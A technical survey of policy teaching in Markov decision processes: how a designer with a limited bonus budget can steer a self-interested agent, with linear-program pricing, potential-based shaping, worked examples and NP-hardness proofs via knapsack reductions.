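# Steering a reinforcement-learning agent with a limited budget of bonuses: hardness, algorithms and robust design

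## The design problem: a designer, an agent and a fixed budget

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Other parties often have a stake in what the agent does but cannot command it. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, give the example of a teacher who wants a student to study well and has a limited number of gold stars to hand out. Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, describe the company behind a navigation app, which may want drivers to try a less-used road and can offer them coupons. In both cases one party, the designer, attaches bonuses to some of the agent's actions, and the agent then does whatever is best for itself. The design problem is to choose bonuses within a fixed budget so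 that the agent's self-interested choice serves the designer as well as possible.

Economists have studied conflicts of this sort since the 1970s as principal-agent problems. In their standard example, an investor hires a portfolio manager who may care more about a safe position or a larger fee than about the investor's returns. The problem here adds a sequence of decisions, each affecting the choices the agent faces later. A bonus on one action can therefore change what the agent does several steps earlier.

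### The agent's decision problem

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, transition probabilities and a reward function. The transition probability P(s,a,s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to each state-action pair. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the finite-horizon version, the agent starts in a state s₀, acts H times and stops.

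A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its value, V(π; r), is the total reward that the agent can expect from following it:

V(π; r) = E[ r(s₀, π(s₀)) + r(s₁, π(s₁)) + … + r(s_{H−1}, π(s_{H−1})) ]

The expectation E averages over the random transitions. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value, and an MDP may have several optimal policies. Writing V_s for the value when the agent starts from state s, the Q-function gives the value of taking action a once and following π from then on:

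Q^π(s,a; r) = r(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P(s,a,s′) · V_{s′}(π; r)

If π is optimal, an agent that takes action a once in state s and then follows π loses Q^π(s, π(s); r) − Q^π(s,a; r). A designer who wants the agent to take a has to make up this loss.

Some tasks have no natural last step, so the sum of their rewards could grow without limit. The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead is worth 8.1 now. Zhang and Parkes use the discounted, infinite-horizon model, and Ben-Porat and colleagues use the undiscounted, finite-horizon one, but the design problem has the same structure in both.

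One more quantity makes the effect of a bonus easy to read. The occupancy measure μ^π(s,a) is the expected number of times that policy π uses the pair (s,a), with later uses discounted where the model discounts. The value of a policy is then a weighted sum of rewards:

V(π; r) = Σ_{s,a} μ^π(s,a) · r(s,a)

A bonus function b(s,a) therefore raises the agent's value for policy π by Σ μ^π(s,a) · b(s,a). For example, if the agent reaches and takes an action with probability one quarter under some policy, a bonus of 4 on that action makes the policy worth 1 more to the agent. A policy that never uses the action gains nothing, so the designer can use bonuses to change how the agent ranks policies.

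### The order of play and the optimisation problem

Two reward functions share one MDP. The agent has r(s,a), the designer has g(s,a), and the agent's policy determines what both of them get. Ben-Porat and colleagues set out the interaction as a Stackelberg game, the game theorists' name for a situation in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds to it:

1. The designer posts a bonus function b. Every bonus is zero or positive, and the bonuses add up to at most B.
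2. The agent sees the bonuses and follows a deterministic policy that maximises its own reward plus the bonuses, r + b.

The agent's response is a best response, and the designer then receives V(π; g). Since the designer can work out how the agent will respond, the game reduces to an optimisation problem:

- maximise V(π; g) over the choice of b
- subject to b(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a
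- Σ_{s,a} b(s,a) ≤ B
- π maximises V(·; r + b)

The objective contains only the designer's own reward g, so the designer gains nothing by leaving part of the budget B unspent. Bonuses cannot be negative, so the designer can make the desired path more attractive but cannot fine the agent for following its present one. The budget limits the total of all bonuses offered, including those the agent never collects.

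The last condition makes the problem unusual because it contains another optimisation problem. A bonus function induces a policy if the policy is a best response to it. The budget therefore determines which policies can be induced, and the designer looks for the one with the highest V(π; g). With no bonuses, these are only the agent's default policies, which are optimal for r alone, and an efficient algorithm can find the one that suits the designer best. A reduction from the knapsack problem shows that the problem becomes NP-hard when the designer can offer bonuses and has to find b and π together. This means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size.

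In the basic model, when the agent has several optimal policies, it picks the one the designer prefers. Ben-Porat and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption loses generality.

Although this report's title refers to a reinforcement-learning agent, the agent in this model does not learn. It knows the transition probabilities, its own rewards and the posted bonuses, and it finds an exactly optimal policy. Zhang and Parkes explicitly assume that their agent can solve its planning problem and acts on the solution. The model describes an agent that has finished learning and settled on an optimal policy for r + b. It does not cover the earlier period, when the agent may never have tried the action that carries the bonus. Ben-Porat and colleagues name learning by the agent, the designer or both as a direction for future work.

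Zhang and Parkes also assume that the agent takes the current bonuses as given and does not reason about later offers. This restriction matters whenever the designer and agent interact repeatedly. For example, the model does not cover a student who slacks off this term in the hope of being offered more gold stars next term.

### An example with four paths

A small example from Ben-Porat and colleagues illustrates the problem. From the start state s₀, the agent goes left to s₁ or right to s₂. From s₁ it goes left to s₃ or right to s₄, and from s₂ it goes left to s₄ or right to s₅. The agent acts twice, so s₃, s₄ and s₅ are terminal. Transitions are deterministic, so each policy produces one of four paths. The table lists the total rewards for each path, summed from the rewards that Ben-Porat and colleagues assign to each step.

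| Path | Actions | Worth to the agent | Worth to the designer | Agent's loss against the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀, s₁, s₄ | left, right | 5 + 3 = 8 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 |
| s₀, s₁, s₃ | left, left | 5 + 2 = 7 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 1 |
| s₀, s₂, s₄ | right, left | 4 + 3 = 7 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 1 |
| s₀, s₂, s₅ | right, right | 4 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 |

Without bonuses, the agent goes left and then right, which gives the agent 8 and the designer 2. The designer would do best if the agent went right twice, which would give the designer 5 and the agent 6.

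Now let B = 1. A path uses each state-action pair at most once, so it cannot collect more than the posted total. The designer's favourite path can therefore rise from 6 to at most 7, and it cannot be induced because bonuses cannot be negative and the default path is still worth at least 8. Either of the two paths worth 7 can be induced, and the designer prefers the one that ends in s₃. A bonus of 1 on the action "left" in s₁ raises that path to 8, level with the default. Under the favourable tie-breaking rule the agent takes it, and the designer's payoff rises from 2 to 3.5, the highest possible with a budget of 1. In the paper's terms, the path is 1-implementable: a posted total of 1 is enough to induce it, but a total of one half is not.

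The published example has a slip here. It puts the bonus on the action "left" in s₃, but s₃ is terminal, so an agent that reaches it has already used both of its actions and can't collect the bonus. The path would still be worth 7, and the default would not change. The bonus should be on the action that leads to s₃.

Placement matters even when the budget is sufficient. With a budget of 2, the designer can put all of it on "right" in s₂. The path to s₅ is then worth 8 to the agent, which again ties with the default, and the designer gets the full 5. If the designer instead puts the 2 on "right" in s₀ to correct the agent's first step, both paths through s₂ gain 2. The agent goes right, then left to s₄, for a total of 9. The designer gets 3, which is less than a well-placed bonus of 1 would have brought.

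In the example, the designer's best payoff is 2 for any budget B below 1. It jumps to 3.5 at B = 1 and to 5 at B = 2, and stays flat between the jumps. A bonus of 0.99 on "left" in s₁ achieves nothing. Ben-Porat and colleagues point out that two arbitrarily close bonus functions can give the designer very different payoffs, so conventional methods for bi-level problems (an optimisation with another inside it) do not help. A method that improves b in small steps by following the slope of the payoff cannot make progress where the payoff is flat, because the slope there is zero.

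### Why potential-based shaping cannot steer

Adding rewards to an MDP is a familiar technique in reinforcement learning, called reward shaping, but its usual purpose is nearly the opposite of the designer's. Programmers usually shape rewards so that the agent learns a task faster and still ends up with a policy that is optimal for the original task.

Badly chosen bonuses defeat that purpose. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent earned a reward whenever it got closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved off again, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen illustrates the problem with a row of states in which each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the programmer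 adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. Going forward and back then gives a net reward of 1, and the agent can repeat this for ever.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that is free of this problem. The programmer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each transition from s to s′ the amount

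F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In Klassen's row of states, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns a reward of 2, but a step back now earns −4. A round trip therefore totals −2, the same as without the bonuses.

The proof starts from the Bellman equation for the optimal Q-function of the original MDP, in which the value of an action equals its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation for the MDP with the added reward F. The optimal Q-function of the shaped MDP is therefore the original one minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, the best action does not change. Klassen notes that the same identity holds for the value of any policy.

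This guarantee means that potential-based shaping can't help a designer who wants to change the agent's behaviour. The four-path example has no discounting, so the theorem requires terminal states to have potential 0. If s₂ has potential 2 and every other state has potential 0, the step from s₀ into s₂ gains 2 and both steps out of s₂ lose 2, so all four paths keep their original values. With any other choice of potentials, the shaping terms along each path cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every path, so the default still leads by 1. A bonus can steer the agent only if it adds more reward to some policies than to others, which potential-based shaping never does.

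Ng and his co-authors also proved a partial converse. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, potential-based terms are the only additions that preserve the optimal policies, under an assumption about the transition probabilities that later work weakened. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies. A bonus that is not potential-based can still fail to change what the agent does. For example, the bonus of 0.99 on "left" in s₁ has no effect on the agent's behaviour because it is smaller than the agent's loss from choosing "left". To steer the agent, the designer needs a bonus that is not potential-based and is large enough in the right place.

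### Where the problem came from

The idea of influencing decision-makers by promising them payments came to computer science from game theory. In 2003 Monderer and Tennenholtz studied an outside party who promises money to the players of a game to change how they play, a problem they called k-implementation. Their games are one-shot, so players have no sequence of states to plan through. Zhang and Parkes stress that the outside party can promise unlimited amounts. The outside party also relies on the players believing those promises.

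Zhang and Parkes extended the question to MDPs in 2008 and called it policy teaching. An interested party attaches bonuses to states, within a limit on the total the agent can expect to collect, and wants the agent to follow the policy that the interested party values most. They proved that finding the best policy the budget can induce is NP-hard, and gave a way to solve instances of moderate size exactly. They also treated the case in which the interested party does not know the agent's rewards and has to infer them from how the agent responds to successive offers.

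A year later, *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, by Zhang, Chen and Parkes, treated policy teaching as a case of environment design. In environment design, the agent has a fixed way of making decisions, and the interested party can make limited changes to its surroundings. These changes need not involve money. A website owner can rearrange its pages, and someone who wants a robot to take another route can put an obstacle in its way. In policy teaching, the change is the bonus function, and the budget limits which bonus functions are admissible. When the agent is indifferent between several decisions, the general formulation has the designer plan for the worst of them, which is more cautious than the basic bonus model. The paper also interprets k-implementation as environment design with several agents, and notes the surprising result from that work that the interested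 party does not always have to pay the promised money when the players behave as desired.

Both papers distinguish their problem from most of principal-agent theory in economics, where the central difficulty is hidden action, meaning that the employer cannot see how hard the employee works. In policy teaching and environment design, the designer can mostly observe the agent's behaviour. The difficulties are computing good incentives for a long sequence of choices and finding out what the agent values.

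Ben-Porat and colleagues returned to the version with known rewards in 2024. They put the bonuses on state-action pairs and capped their total, which gives the optimisation problem stated above. Earlier work had provided exact programs without a guarantee on running time, or had changed the model of the agent to make the problem smoother. Ben-Porat and colleagues identified two classes of MDP in which the problem remains NP-hard but a fast algorithm can come provably close to the best design: trees with random transitions, and finite-horizon processes with no randomness.

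## What counts against the budget, and what one chosen policy costs

The optimisation problem stated above fixes four choices that other papers make differently: what counts against the budget, where the bonuses go, whether the designer may use penalties, and whether the designer gains anything by spending less. Each choice affects what a policy costs, and some determine whether the designer can induce the policy at all.

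### Four choices before any computation

The budget used so far is a posted budget, which caps Σ b(s,a). A cap on the expected payout limits Σ μ^π(s,a) · b(s,a), the amount the agent collects on average when it follows the intended policy π. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a posted budget, as Ben-Porat and colleagues do. Zhang and Parkes cap the expected payout in their value-based work. They also do so in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), which studies the simpler task of inducing one given policy. *Multiagent Policy Teaching* (Dufton and Larson, 2009) keeps this task and cap for a designer who faces several agents at once.

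The posted total can be larger or smaller than the expected payout. The earlier bonus of 4, which the agent collects with probability one quarter, adds 4 to the posted total but only 1 to the expected payout. A bonus of 1 on an action that the agent repeats forever adds 1 to the posted total, but with a discount factor of 0.9 it adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 to the expected payout.

The right convention depends on when the designer bears the cost. A firm that pays customers only after they buy something cares about the payout. Wu and colleagues mainly apply their work to network security, where a defender sets up decoy hosts to lure an attacker away from the real ones. The "bonus" is the value the attacker sees in a decoy. The defender has to build the decoy whether or not the attacker ever finds it, so the posted total is the natural measure. Ben-Porat and colleagues remark in a footnote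 that their methods also work when the budget limits the bonuses realised. The appendix they cite for this treats a different extension, in which a bonus of the same size costs more on some state-action pairs than on others. For example, an employer may have to pay more to motivate someone to take on a hard project than a routine task.

Models also differ in where the bonuses go. Zhang and Parkes, and Dufton and Larson, attach them to states, so the agent collects the bonus whatever it does there. Wu and colleagues attach them only to a selected set of states. State bonuses can reward the agent for reaching a state but not for choosing a particular action there, so they cannot induce some policies. Zhang and Parkes give the example of a process with two states and two actions, "stay" and "move", in which the designer wants the agent to stay wherever it is. The agent strictly prefers staying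 in the first state only if that state has the higher reward, and strictly prefers staying in the second only if the second does. No assignment of rewards to states can satisfy both conditions, so the best the designer can do is make the agent indifferent. Bonuses on state-action pairs solve this problem because the designer can reward "stay" in both states.

Most of this work rules out penalties, but *Envy-free Policy Teaching to Multiple Agents*, by Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, allows them. It shows that if the agent's own rewards lie between −h and h, a penalty slightly larger than 2h/(1 − γ) on every unwanted action is enough to enforce any deterministic policy, because no later reward can make up for it. With h = 1 and γ = 0.9, the penalty is a little over 20. An agent that complies never incurs it, so the expected payout is zero and a cap on payments would not restrict the designer.

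Gan and colleagues therefore use another measure of how much budget an adjustment uses, the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared adjustments. It counts a penalty as much as a bonus of the same size, and it is smaller when the same total adjustment is spread out. Suppose the agent has two actions, and the one we want it to take earns 2 less than the other. A bonus of 2 on that action closes the gap and has a norm of 2. A bonus of 1 on it and a penalty of 1 on the other also close the gap, but with a norm of about 1.41.

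Penalties also matter when several agents receive separate offers. Gan and colleagues require the offers to be fair, meaning that no agent would rather have another's. A fair set of offers always exists when penalties are allowed, but may not exist with bonuses alone, even for two agents with identical rewards but discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5.

The last choice is whether to cap spending or deduct it from the designer's value. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) sets no cap. Its designer maximises its own value minus w · C(b), where C is a cost function for the bonuses b and w is the weight given to that cost. The two approaches can lead to different policies. In the four-path example, the designer gets 2 with no bonuses, 3.5 for a posted total of 1 and 5 for a posted total of 2. Deducting w times the posted total changes these to 2, 3.5 − w and 5 − 2w. The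 last is largest when w is below 1.5, the first is largest when w is above 1.5, and all three are equal when w is exactly 1.5. A designer with a budget of 1 would choose the path worth 3.5, but no weight makes that path the only best choice, so tuning w is not a reliable substitute for a hard budget.

| Source | Bonuses attach to | Penalties | How spending enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Parkes | states | no | cap on expected payout |
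| Dufton and Larson | states, with the same bonuses for every agent | no | cap on expected payout |
| Wu and colleagues | selected states | no | cap on posted total |
| Ben-Porat and colleagues | state-action pairs | no | cap on posted total |
| Gan and colleagues | state-action pairs, set separately for each agent | yes | norm of the adjustments, to be minimised |
| Wei and colleagues | state-action pairs, set separately for each agent | no | weighted cost deducted from the designer's value |

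### A linear program for one policy

Suppose that the designer has already chosen a policy π and wants to know its price. Ben-Porat and colleagues call the bonus function with the smallest posted total that induces π its minimal implementation. The designer can find it with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns. The unknowns here are the bonuses b(s,a) and the values v(s) that the agent can expect from each state once the bonuses are in place:

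- minimise Σ_{s,a} b(s,a)
- subject to b(s,a) ≥ 0 for every s and a
- v(s) = r(s,π(s)) + b(s,π(s)) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s,π(s),s′) · v(s′) for every s
- v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + b(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s,a,s′) · v(s′) for every s and every other action a

The equations make v the value of following π. The inequalities ensure that the agent cannot gain in any state by taking another action once and then returning to π. By the Bellman condition, π is optimal and so is a best response.

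The program is easy to solve because fixing π makes its rewards and transition probabilities known numbers, so no two unknowns multiply each other. A process with 20 states and 5 actions gives a program with 100 bonuses and 20 values, which standard methods solve quickly. If π were also unknown, the choice of which action gets the equation in each state would be an additional unknown. The same process has 5²⁰ deterministic policies, about 95 trillion, so the designer cannot solve the program for each one and keep the best that the budget allows.

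Switching to the expected payout changes only the objective, which becomes Σ μ^π(s,a) · b(s,a). Since π is fixed, the occupancy measure is a list of known numbers and the program remains linear. Zhang and Parkes minimise this quantity, with bonuses on states. They take their optimality constraints from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for reward functions that would make an observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell had shown in 2000 that these reward functions are exactly the solutions of a set of linear inequalities:

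(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a

Here R is the vector of state rewards, P_π and P_a are the transition matrices for following π and for always taking action a, and I is the identity matrix. The vector (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under π, so the inequality compares the expected value of the next state under the wanted action with its expected value under action a. Immediate rewards cancel because they depend only on the state. Ng and Russell used the inequalities to explain given behaviour, while the designer uses them to find rewards that will produce it, where R is the agent's own rewards plus the bonuses. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) again uses a linear program to induce a given policy when the designer knows the agent's rewards.

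Zhang and Parkes replace the zero on the right-hand side with a small positive number ε, which the designer has to fix in advance, so that the agent strictly prefers π. If the program required only a strict preference, it would have no smallest solution. In the four-path example, any bonus above 1 on "left" in s₁ makes the agent strictly prefer the path to s₃, but a bonus of exactly 1 does not, so any bonus that works could be smaller and still work. This problem disappears when ties count as success. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that every policy that some bonus function can induce then has a minimal implementation, because the set of bonus functions that induce it includes its boundary.

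The program as written can use up budget on bonuses for behaviour that never occurs, because it makes π optimal even in states that the agent never visits under π. If the designer cares only about behaviour from the start state, they can drop the equation in each unvisited state and require the inequality for every action there. The values v(s) in those states are then upper bounds on what the agent could earn by going there, which is enough to rule out a profitable detour.

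A cap on spending adds one linear constraint to the program. If the program then has no solution, the designer can't induce the policy within the budget. Dufton and Larson extend the test to several agents who act separately but all face the same bonuses, like visitors to one website. Each agent adds its own constraints, but the agents' different rewards change only the constant in each constraint. The designer can therefore keep only the strictest constraint for each state-action pair, so the program doesn't grow with the number of agents. If no bonus function works for everyone, the designer may want to reach as many agents as possible. Here too, the cost is easy to compute once the target is fixed, but the target is hard to choose. Dufton and Larson's method tries subsets of agents one after another, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional agent.

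### Paying for each deviation separately

Ben-Porat and colleagues also give a formula that needs no linear program. Let π₀ be the agent's default policy. For each state in which the designer wants an action a that differs from the default, it posts

b(s,a) = Q^{π₀}(s, π₀(s); r) − Q^{π₀}(s,a; r)

This is how much the agent loses by departing once from its default policy. In reinforcement learning, it is the negative of the advantage of action a.

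The local formula induces the wanted policy in any MDP because the bonuses leave the value of every state unchanged. In each state, the bonus raises the value of the wanted action exactly to that of the default action. The best the agent can get from that state stays the same, so the bonus does not affect the comparison between actions in earlier states. The agent's default values therefore still satisfy the Bellman equation after the designer has posted all the bonuses, and the wanted action is among the best in every state. Other bonuses can sometimes induce the same policy with a lower posted total.

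In the four-path example, suppose the target is the designer's favourite path, right and then right. In s₂ the agent's default action is worth 3 and "right" is worth 2, so the bonus there is 1. In s₀ the default is worth 8, while going right and then following the default is worth 4 + 3 = 7, so the bonus there is also 1. The total is 2, the same as in the earlier solution, which put both units on "right" in s₂. A policy can therefore have more than one minimal implementation.

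In a tree, the agent can enter each state except the first from only one other state, its parent, though transitions may still be random. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the local bonuses for trees use the least budget possible. They call the result an indifference observation, because these bonuses only make up the agent's losses and leave it exactly as well off as it was with none. An algorithm can therefore calculate how much budget a change in one state requires without knowing which bonuses the designer has posted further down the tree, and the fast approximation for trees relies on this. Exact indifference also makes the design fragile, since the agent can return to its default if it slightly misreads a bonus.

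Ben-Porat and colleagues argue by induction, from the leaves of the tree up to the root. The following accounting argument does not come from their paper, but it leads to the same result and shows where it stops holding. Take any bonus function that induces π, in a process without discounting where the agent never returns to a state. For each state s that π can reach, let e(s) be the agent's surplus, its value from s with the bonuses minus its default value from s without them. The surplus cannot be negative, because the agent could always follow its default policy and bonuses never reduce its rewards. Write ℓ(s) for the bonus that the local formula puts on the wanted action in s, which is zero if that action is as good as the default. Rearranging the equation for the agent's value gives

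b(s,π(s)) = ℓ(s) + e(s) − Σ_{s′} P(s,π(s),s′) · e(s′)

Each surplus e(s′) appears once with a plus sign, in the equation for s′ itself. It also appears with a minus sign in the equation for every state that leads to s′. Adding up the equations for all the states that π can reach gives

Σ b(s,π(s)) = Σ ℓ(s) + Σ_{s′} e(s′) · (1 − inflow(s′))

where inflow(s′) is the sum of the transition probabilities into s′ from all the states that π can reach. In a tree, each state has only one parent, so its inflow is at most 1 and a surplus can never reduce the total. The local bonuses, which leave no surplus anywhere, are therefore the cheapest. The start state has an inflow of zero, so any surplus there adds to the cost in full, and every minimal implementation leaves the agent's value from the start unchanged.

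Ben-Porat and colleagues claim that the indifference result holds at every state in the tree, which is slightly too strong. In the four-path process, putting both units of bonus on "right" in s₂ raises the agent's value from s₂ from 3 to 4, although the posted total is still the minimum. (This process is not quite a tree because s₄ has two parents, but splitting s₄ into two end states makes it one without changing any of the numbers.) The result does hold at every state for the local bonuses.

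### When the price equals the agent's loss

If transitions are deterministic, the designer can price a policy without computing any individual bonus. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that a posted budget of B is enough to induce π if and only if

V(π; r) ≥ V(π₀; r) − B

In other words, the policy is affordable exactly when following it costs the agent at most B.

One direction of the proof uses the same argument that ruled out the designer's favourite path at B = 1, which holds whenever the agent uses each state-action pair at most once. In the other direction, the designer posts the local bonuses along the path. Each bonus is the agent's default value from the current state, minus the reward for the step, minus the default value from the next state. When these are added up, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving V(π₀; r) − V(π; r), the agent's total loss.

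The test can fail if the agent uses a pair more than once. Suppose an agent acts three times in a single state, and each time can either rest, for a reward of 1, or work, for nothing. Working every time loses it 3 in reward, but a single standing bonus of 1 on "work" is enough because the agent collects it three times. Ben-Porat and colleagues first assume that the process has no cycles. They handle processes with cycles by giving every state a separate copy for each time step. Each bonus then applies at only one step, and the bonuses posted for the working agent total 3, as the test predicts. The test also requires a unit of bonus to use the same amount of budget on every pair. Otherwise, the agent's loss no longer determines how much budget the designer needs.

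Randomness makes the test fail in the other direction. Suppose the agent starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and in each state the wanted action loses the agent 1 and leads to a separate end state. The agent's expected loss is 1, because it starts in only one of them. The designer does not know which and must post a bonus of 1 in each, for a total of 2.

### An example with a shared state

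A small change to this process shows how the local formula can assign more in bonuses than necessary. The example and its arithmetic do not come from any of the papers. The agent again starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. From either state it can exit for a reward of 1 or move to a shared third state, s₃, for a reward of 0. Its only action in s₃ is "finish", which also has a reward of 0. Without bonuses the agent exits, but the designer wants it to move.

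In both starting states, exiting is worth 1 and moving is worth 0. The local formula therefore gives a bonus of 1 for "move" in each of s₁ and s₂, for a posted total of 2. The designer can instead put a single bonus of 1 on "finish" in s₃. Moving is then worth 1 from either state, the same as exiting, and the posted total is 1.

The linear program finds the cheaper solution. If b₁ and b₂ are the bonuses on "move" in the two starting states and b₃ is the bonus on "finish", the agent is willing to move when b₁ + b₃ ≥ 1 and b₂ + b₃ ≥ 1. The smallest total that satisfies both conditions is 1, with b₃ = 1 and b₁ = b₂ = 0. In the accounting formula, the inflow into s₃ is 2, so a surplus of 1 there reduces the posted total by 1. With n starting states that all lead to s₃, the local formula gives a total of n, while the shared bonus still totals 1, so the local formula can overpay by any amount.

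This contradicts Ben-Porat and colleagues' claim, which they do not restrict to trees, that the local bonuses are a minimal implementation of any policy the budget can induce. In their proof, they assume that bonuses that raise the agent's values by more, summed over all states, must also have a larger posted total. In the example, the shared bonus raises the agent's value by 1 in each of s₁, s₂ and s₃, while the two local bonuses raise it only in s₁ and s₂, yet the shared bonus has the smaller total. The error does not affect the two classes of process for which they design algorithms. In a tree, no state has an inflow above 1. In a deterministic process without cycles, the agent follows a single path from the start and enters each state on it once. The example falls outside these classes, and a designer with a budget of 1 who relied on the local formula would wrongly reject its policy.

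In the example, the expected payout is 1 under either design. The local bonuses pay 1 whether the agent starts in s₁ or s₂, and the shared bonus pays 1 when the agent reaches s₃, which it always does. In general, any bonus function that induces π must leave the agent with at least its default value, so the bonuses it collects must on average cover its loss, V(π₀; r) − V(π; r). The local bonuses leave the agent with exactly its default value, so their expected payout equals this loss. With bonuses on state-action pairs and a cap on the expected payout, the minimum budget needed to induce a policy is therefore always the agent's expected loss, whether or not transitions are random and states are shared.

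## Why choosing the best policy to induce is NP-hard

A designer can compute the budget needed to induce one policy with a single linear program, but finding the best policy within a fixed budget means comparing many. The comparison is short when the agent makes only one decision. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard method for that case, which finds the smallest payments that make the agent choose each action and then picks the best action to pay for. When the agent makes a sequence of decisions, there are usually too many policies to check one by one.

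A large number of policies does not by itself make a problem hard. The agent chooses among just as many when it plans, and dynamic programming finds its best policy quickly. We need a proof of NP-hardness to show that the designer has no similarly fast algorithm unless P = NP.

### Reductions and the knapsack problem

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, although nobody has proved it.

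The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is to reduce a known NP-hard problem to it. The reduction translates every instance of the known problem into an instance of the new one in polynomial time, so that a solution to the new instance gives a solution to the original. A polynomial-time algorithm for the new problem would therefore also solve the known one in polynomial time.

Both proofs for the design problem start from the knapsack problem. There are n items, and item i has a value v_i and a weight c_i. The task is to choose whole items to maximize their total value while keeping their total weight at or below a capacity C.

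### A chain of take-or-leave decisions

Zhang and Parkes turn the items into a chain of decisions, in which the agent takes or leaves each item in turn. The process has 2n + 2 states: a start state, a "taken" and a "left" state for each item, and a terminal state. From either state for one item, the agent can move to either state for the next.

Entering the "taken" state for item i gives the agent a reward of −c_i · γ^(−i) and the designer a reward of v_i · γ^(−i). All other rewards are zero. The factor γ^(−i) cancels the discounting, because the agent enters this state after i steps. For example, if γ = 0.9 and the second item has weight 0.5, taking it gives the agent a reward of about −0.617, which is worth −0.5 at the start.

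Without bonuses, the agent takes no items. A bonus of c_i · γ^(−i) on the "taken" state offsets the agent's loss on item i and adds c_i to the expected payout. If the expected payout is capped at C, the designer can therefore induce the agent to take any set of items that fits in the knapsack.

The published proof shows only that these bonuses are sufficient. We must also show that the designer cannot induce a heavier set within the same budget. This holds because the bonuses the agent collects must cover its loss, which here is the total weight of the items it takes. The policies the designer can induce within the budget therefore correspond exactly to the sets that fit in the knapsack, and the best of them solves the knapsack problem.

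### Random branching into gadgets

Ben-Porat and colleagues prove the same result for a posted budget, using a different process. From the start state, the process moves to one of n small sub-processes, called gadgets, each with probability 1/n. In gadget i the agent goes left or right. Going left gives the agent a reward of −c_i and the designer a reward of v_i, and going right gives both zero. The budget B equals the capacity C.

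The agent only ever visits one gadget, but the designer does not know which one and has to post the bonuses in advance. The proof has two directions:

1. Take a set of items that fits in the knapsack and has total value v. The designer posts a bonus of c_i on "left" in the gadget of each chosen item. The posted total is the weight of the set, which is at most B. The agent is then indifferent in those gadgets and goes left, because it breaks ties in the designer's favour. The designer's expected payoff is v/n.
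2. Take any bonus function within the budget, and suppose it gives the designer a payoff of v/n. Choose the items in whose gadgets the agent goes left. The bonus on "left" in each of these gadgets must be at least c_i, so the chosen items together weigh at most the posted total, which is at most B = C. They fit in the knapsack and their total value is v.

The designer's best payoff is therefore 1/n times the best knapsack value. The result also holds with a cap on the expected payout instead of a posted budget. A bonus of c_i then uses c_i/n of the cap, so a cap of C/n gives the designer the same choice of items.

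### Three gadgets and a budget of 1

A small instance with three gadgets, each reached with probability 1/3, shows where the difficulty comes from. Going left costs the agent 0.6 in the first gadget and 0.5 in each of the other two. It gives the designer 0.8 in the first and 0.6 in each of the others. The table lists the cost and the designer's gain for each selection of gadgets.

| Gadgets where the agent goes left | Posted total | Designer's payoff |
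|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.5 | 0.6/3 = 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.0 | 1.2/3 = 0.40 |
| 1, and either 2 or 3 | 1.1 | 1.4/3 ≈ 0.47 |
| all three | 1.6 | 2.0/3 ≈ 0.67 |

With B = 1, a natural rule is to buy gadgets in decreasing order of value per unit of cost. This ratio is 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33 for gadget 1 and 1.2 for each of the other two, so the designer buys gadget 1 first. The remaining 0.4 is not enough for either of the others, so the designer gets 0.8/3. Buying the other two instead uses the whole budget and yields 1.2/3, which is 50% more.

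The rule can do far worse. Suppose one gadget requires 0.01 in bonuses and is worth 0.02, and another requires 1 and is worth 1. With a budget of 1, the rule picks the first, which leaves too little budget for the second, and gets 2% of the best payoff.

The rule fails because the agent goes left in a gadget only when the designer offers the full required bonus. The leftover 0.4 is four fifths of what gadget 2 requires, so putting it on "left" there changes nothing. If the agent instead responded proportionally, going left four fifths of the time, the leftover would add 0.48/3, for a total of 1.28/3, and choosing gadgets in order of value per unit of bonus would be optimal.

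The designer also can't build up a good selection step by step as the budget grows. Gadget 1 is the best choice at a budget of 0.6, but the best selection leaves it out at 1.0 and includes it again at 1.1.

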